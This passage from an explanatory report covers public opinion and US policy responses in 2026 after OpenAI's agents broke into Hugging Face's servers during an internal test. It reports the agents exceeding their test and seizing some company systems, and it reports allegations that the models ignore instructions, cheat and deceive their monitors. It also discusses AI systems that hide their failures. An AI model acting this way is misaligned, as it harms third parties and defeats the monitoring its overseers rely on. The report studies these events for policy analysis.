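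Public opinion on nuclear power and AI started in different places, which may explain part of the difference. In 1977 more than two-thirds of Americans wanted more nuclear plants, so many people had a favourable view that an accident could change. By the summer of 2026 most Americans already thought AI was moving too quickly, so the breach could mainly confirm that view.

### Do people judge all AI by one failure?

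Polls taken after an accident can't separate its effect from that of everything else in the news. Experiments can, because researchers choose at random who hears about a failure, but they are fairly uncommon in this field. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 works on public attitudes to AI and found that nearly 60% used surveys, while only 12.4% used survey experiments. It also found more public support for AI where it assists human skill, as in medical diagnosis, than where it replaces judgement or threatens civil liberties.

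*Algorithmic Transference* (2023), by Chiara Longoni, Luca Cian and Ellie Kyung, reports 13 experiments with 3,724 participants on how far people generalise from a mistake. Participants learned that either an algorithm or a person had made a mistake in a public service, such as deciding who receives benefits. They then judged how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to fail. They generalised more from the algorithm's mistake than from the person's. The researchers attributed this to a belief that algorithms are more alike than people are.

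*The AI Double Standard* (2025), by Aikaterina Manoli, Janet Pauketat and Jacy Reese Anthis, studied immoral acts rather than mistakes. In the first experiment, with 720 participants, an assistant behaved immorally, and participants thought worse of both that assistant and assistants of its kind in general. The effect was about the same whether the assistant was a chatbot or a human. In the second experiment, with 684 participants, the wrongdoer had a name and was described simply as an AI or a human. This time the bad impression spread to other AIs but not to other humans. The name seems to have led people to see the human, but not the AI, as an individual.

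If readers treat AI systems in this way, a breach by OpenAI's agents will damage the reputation of every company that sells agents, including careful ones. Generalising like this can be a mistake, as when somebody distrusts a hospital's scanning software because of a chatbot. But some generalising from OpenAI's agents is justified, because its rivals train their agents in similar ways. The experiments measured participants' views right after they read a short account, so they cannot show whether the effect lasts until the next poll. They also do not contradict the flat result from July, because people may have become more suspicious of AI agents without changing their answer about the pace of AI.

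### Do extinction headlines crowd out other worries?

Critics of the loss-of-control reading often complain that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and the spread of false information. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this claim in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, people read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. Throughout, participants worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

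This is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, that people have a fixed amount of worry and direct it at the most dramatic danger. It doesn't show whether newspapers and parliaments, which do have limited space and time, neglect ordinary harms when they focus on extraordinary ones. The ABC poll of October 2026 fits the experimental result. After months of stories about rogue agents and the end of humanity, 65% of Americans saw a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs, nearly twice the share who saw a high risk of extinction.

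## Do accidents lead governments to act?

By early December 2026, less than five months after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, the US Congress had passed no law in response. But California had sued OpenAI, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, had demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic. The heads of six technology companies had also signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. Some of this had begun before the breach, and several other alarms about AI followed within weeks, so the breach did not cause all of it.

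### The hope for a warning shot

People who worry about existential risk have long debated whether a warning shot would lead to regulation. A warning shot usually means an accident that makes many doubters take the danger seriously, but a stricter definition requires it to change the minds of more than half of those who had been sceptical or dismissive. Even Covid-19, which killed millions of people, probably did not persuade half of the doubters that a pandemic could end humanity.

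Some who used the strict definition expected such events to be rare. They argued that a weak AI would not frighten anyone, while an AI strong enough to try to take over would either succeed or wait until it could. Critics replied that AI systems would fail in many smaller ways that looked like malice, such as stealing money or threatening users. The breach supports the critics, because the agents did something alarming without trying to take over. But the critics also worried that developers might gradually remove the failures they can see and end up with only the AI systems that hide their failures.

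The hope that accidents will lead to regulation depends on how politicians behave. It is hard to persuade a government to restrict a profitable industry over something that has never happened. After an accident, campaigners can ask it to prevent a repeat, which is a much more ordinary request.

Other campaigners think this hope is naive. In their view, people recognise a warning only if they already know what such an event would mean and can see what to do next. Suppose an AI that runs intensive-care equipment kills patients in several hospitals. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty software update, and most people have lost interest by the time investigators trace the deaths to the AI.

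A warning shot could also increase investment in AI, because a government that fears a rival country may want agents that can break into a technology company.

### Why some disasters change the law

In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998) and related work, the political scientist Thomas Birkland compared how disasters such as earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents affect policy. He calls an event a potential focusing event if it is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, and becomes known to officials and the public at about the same time. He says "potential" because many such events change very little.

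Birkland argues that a disaster mainly pushes a subject up the political agenda. Groups that want change then present the disaster as a sign of a wider problem, while groups that benefit from the existing rules try to limit the attention it gets. Whether policy changes depends heavily on who is organised and has a proposal ready. American earthquakes gave seismologists and engineers a chance to press for measures they had already worked out. Hurricanes did less to change policy, and no comparable group was pressing for change after them.

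Even a successful focusing event can take a long time to produce a law. Congress had argued for more than a decade about who should pay for oil spills when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. The Oil Pollution Act became law in August 1990, 17 months later. An assessment five months after the spill would have missed this effect.

The breach of Hugging Face meets most of Birkland's conditions. It was sudden, it suggested that worse could happen, and most officials learned of OpenAI's part when everyone else did. Campaigners had proposals ready and faced well-funded opponents. Birkland's account therefore predicts a burst of attention, renewed interest in existing proposals and a dispute over what the breach meant. The optimistic view of warning shots predicts that many doubters will change sides and that new restrictions will follow.

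| Response | Under way before the breach? | Did officials cite the breach? | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, introduced 23 July | Not known | Its sponsor spoke of AI systems that "go rogue" | No; in committee |
| FRONTIER Act, introduced in July | Yes; it grew out of a June draft | Its sponsor stressed the weakness of voluntary rules | No; its sponsors disagree about changes |
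| Stop Rogue AI Act, announced 9 September | Not known | Yes | No |
| AI Emergency Button Act, 16 September | Not known | Its sponsor stressed AI that improves itself | No; one senator blocked it |
| FTC inquiry | Reportedly yes | It covers safety incidents in general | Yes; companies must answer its demands |
| California's investigation and lawsuit | No | Yes | Not yet; the state wants a court order |
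| White House accord, 29 September | Not known | It followed a wider alarm about AI | No |
| Federal demand that companies report incidents, October | No | It followed an incident at Anthropic | Unclear |

### Bills without a law

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's admission. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), companies would have to keep the ability to stop their systems and report certain incidents within 15 days. Fines would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The bill covers only systems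 that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train and that earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year.

It is unclear whether the bill would have applied to the breach. The bill excludes incidents that occur during structured testing, and it covers only systems that a company offers to others. OpenAI's agents were taking a test, and one of the models was unreleased. A lawyer could argue that the bill would still have applied, because another model was already on sale and Hugging Face's servers were not part of the test.

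In July, OpenAI could probably have stopped its agents, but it either failed to notice what they were doing or failed to act on the signs, so a missing off switch was again not the main problem. Giella (2026) reports in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* that Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates wanted lawmakers to concentrate on mandatory monitoring. Gates said that AI systems could not yet "autonomously grab computers" and resist a shutdown. That is a little less reassuring given that the agents controlled some of OpenAI's own systems, but better monitoring would have helped more than a switch. The 15-day deadline might have made no difference, because OpenAI came forward ten days after the attack began.

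The FRONTIER Act deals more directly with the weaknesses that the breach exposed. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), it would set up independent assessments of AI companies and allow the commerce secretary to suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". But its sponsors, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, had begun work on it before the breach. They still disagree about how far it should override state laws, which lawmakers were already arguing about in 2025. The original version would stop states from adding their own audit and incident-reporting requirements. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), Trahan has been rewriting it to override only weaker state laws, and Obernolte has not accepted the changes.

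Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, made the clearest reference to the breach when they announced the Stop Rogue AI Act. Their bill would have a federal standards agency write guidelines for finding AI agents, checking who built them and withdrawing their access.

Other proposals were more a response to the September warnings. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) describes talks about a duty of care, under which the government could ask AI companies to prove that they were taking reasonable precautions. Reuters attributed the alarm to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and the industry leaders' call for a slowdown, and did not mention the breach.

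Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went furthest, with a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on the most powerful systems until a new department had written safety rules. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) reports that offenders could face up to 20 years in prison. Casar justified the bill by pointing out that the billionaires developing the technology admit that it endangers lives. He could make that argument because of the industry's own warnings, not because of a break-in at a software company.

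Senator Rand Paul, a Republican, blocked the AI Emergency Button Act, which would have required advanced AI models to have a kill switch. Its sponsor, the Republican John Kennedy, had asked for unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can stop by objecting. Some news reports said that the Senate had blocked the bill, but its failure is little evidence of how many senators supported it. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). He proposed a committee to study the danger first, and Kennedy refused because he thought another study would cause more delay.

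By then, the House had only one week of work left before its break for the midterm elections. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, described the window for passing a law before the elections as "essentially shut". Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on Kennedy's bill, Sanders's bill or one by Senator Josh Hawley.

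The AI Kill Switch Act was still in committee on 26 November. Lieu, newly elected to the House Democratic leadership, wanted Congress to pass it before new members took their seats in January. On 4 December, the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that there was still no clear consensus on which ideas might make it into a final law.

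### Investigators used the laws they had

Prosecutors and regulators could act without a legislative vote. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November. Lecher's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) quotes him calling the Hugging Face breach "entirely foreseeable". The suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, neither of which California wrote for AI. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI does not have to do either unless he wins or the two sides settle.

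Bonta is arguing in court that OpenAI was negligent. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he dismisses "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems run amok" and blames a company culture that put growth ahead of safety. But he also cites evidence that the models are hard to control, alleging that they ignore instructions, cheat and try to deceive the systems that monitor them. If the models do behave this way, testing them without proper monitoring was even more careless.

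OpenAI replied that Bonta had singled it out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". The company uses the loss-of-control reading as a defence, since a shared problem is harder to blame on one firm. But a company that knows of an industry-wide danger will struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen an accident.

The investigation also produced new information. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state alleges OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give full details. OpenAI has not yet had a chance to defend itself in court, and the state may be counting minor lapses. Even so, an official with subpoena power learned of many more cases than the public had heard about.

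Attorneys general from 15 states jointly demanded answers from OpenAI about the breach. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* attributes the breach to an experimental model that OpenAI had "released", although the agents were taking an internal test. Campaigners who predicted confusion after a warning shot could cite this description as an example, but the states still acted.

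The FTC's inquiry is weaker evidence that the breach led officials to act. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reports that the inquiry began before OpenAI's admission in July. But she also wrote on 30 September that it had been going on "for weeks", which is an odd description of more than two months, so the start date is uncertain. The breach may still have widened the inquiry or made it more urgent.

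On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each. The agency sought documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, and planned to make executives testify (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). The companies have to respond, but the demands set no new safety rules.

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has accused AI companies of trying to panic Americans into supporting rules that would keep out smaller competitors. His suspicion of their motives resembles the publicity reading, yet he is investigating the same companies over safety. Officials can evidently act against a careless company without believing in the danger of extinction, which may partly explain why enforcement moved faster than legislation.

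### Trump's refusal and the voluntary accord

President Trump resisted new restrictions throughout. On 14 September he dismissed the idea of an AI takeover as a "hoax" and said that existing powers were enough to regulate and prosecute technology companies. A week later he told the United Nations that he wanted no part of international AI regulation.

On 29 September he signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. It calls for internal and external auditors to assess safety, and leaves open later regulation. But it is voluntary, and Walker notes that the companies mostly agreed to do what they were already doing. Such an accord can give a president something to announce without requiring companies to change. The industry's leaders had asked for a slower pace about two weeks earlier, so their request probably influenced the accord more than the events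 of July did.

The administration grew stricter in October, when the Super Intelligence Force, a new federal body that Ferguson co-chairs, told all AI companies to report incidents immediately and fix the causes. Curi describes this as a response to Anthropic's "fraudulent" use of government systems. Officials called the instruction a mandate, but it is unclear what penalty a company would face for not reporting an incident. The instruction, prompted by a different accident, would be a bigger change than the accord if the government can enforce it.

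Trump's behaviour offers little support for the fear that a warning shot would make governments race to build AI. He considers AI vital to the stock market and to competition with other countries, and he has objected to anything that might hold the industry back. But his administration had already mostly left the industry alone before the breach, and he does not seem to have cited the agents' skill as a reason to build faster.

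### What the midterm elections changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, with at least 259 seats to the Republicans' 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites one exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice. The question combined AI with data centres, so voters angry about electricity prices would be counted together with voters afraid of rogue agents.

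Voters showed much more concern about data centres. They passed more than 40 local measures to restrict them, including 21 in Ohio. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* argues that these measures were the closest AI came to being on the ballot. The institute favours free markets and might play down a vote for regulation, but Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026) also stresses anger over data centres. NDTV Profit also mentions concern about AI-enabled hacking. The breach may have contributed to the public mood, but we can't tell from the election results how much.

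The election could still help the bills that followed the breach. The new House will include Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, the lawmakers behind AI laws in California and Colorado. More than two dozen members have already formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to respond quickly when an AI system malfunctions by consulting contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies. The caucus won't be able to force companies to answer questions about a malfunction, but it should give Congress a group responsible for asking them.

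Trump had promised before the election to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost. Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. Even if all the Democrats agreed, an override would need roughly 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Some Republicans support AI safety bills, but voting to overrule a president of their own party is harder than supporting a bill.

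Lawmakers seemed closer to agreement on computer chips. Members of both parties tried to add limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill, which Congress was already preparing to pass, and the leaders of both parties in the House supported the idea. Several bills on chip exports were already drafted. Supporters of AI safety bills also had drafts, but they had no larger bill to attach them to and no agreement on state laws.

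### Which theory did better?

Birkland's account fits the record better than the hope that an accident will serve as a warning shot. The breach put AI agents on the agenda and gave sponsors a new argument for their bills. Opponents limited its effect by asking for more study or calling the larger danger a hoax. The contrast with chip exports also fits his view that having a proposal ready matters, although rivalry with China makes chip exports an easier subject for both parties.

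There is no sign that the breach met the strict definition of a warning shot. The polls barely moved in July, and nobody has shown that most sceptical officials changed their minds. It is harder to rule out that the breach met the looser definition. Nat Purser, who works for an organisation that wants compulsory audits of AI companies, said in December that she was more optimistic about a federal law than she had been a year earlier, partly because the public was paying more attention. But she has an interest in saying so, and she was describing the effect of the whole year, not just the breach.

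The campaigners who said people need an explanation before an accident happens were largely right. Lieu described a danger of losing control and Bonta described a reckless company, and both explanations existed before the breach. OpenAI identified its own agents fairly quickly, so the confusion was mostly about what the breach meant. The response could well be slower after an accident with several possible causes, like the deaths in the imagined hospitals.

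Birkland's account says that some disasters change policy and others don't. It can therefore fit either outcome, which makes its success less impressive unless somebody used it to make a prediction beforehand. It also explains attention better than it explains the content of a law. If Congress passes the AI Kill Switch Act in 2027, people who hoped for a warning shot will reasonably say that the breach helped it pass.

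Nobody can observe how the autumn would have gone without the breach. Coxon might still have resigned, the heads of AI companies might still have called for a slowdown, and voters would still have objected to data centres. States can also legislate without an accident on this scale. California's SB 53 was in force six months before the breach, and New York had also passed an AI safety law by then.

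Anthropic is the closest comparison to OpenAI because it also disclosed break-ins by its models during tests. Both companies received the same kind of demand from the FTC, but California sued only OpenAI, over the breach of Hugging Face. The difference may be due to the number of agents involved, the employees' warnings that were ignored, or the order in which the companies disclosed the break-ins. It is impossible to tell which mattered most from two companies that differ in so many ways.
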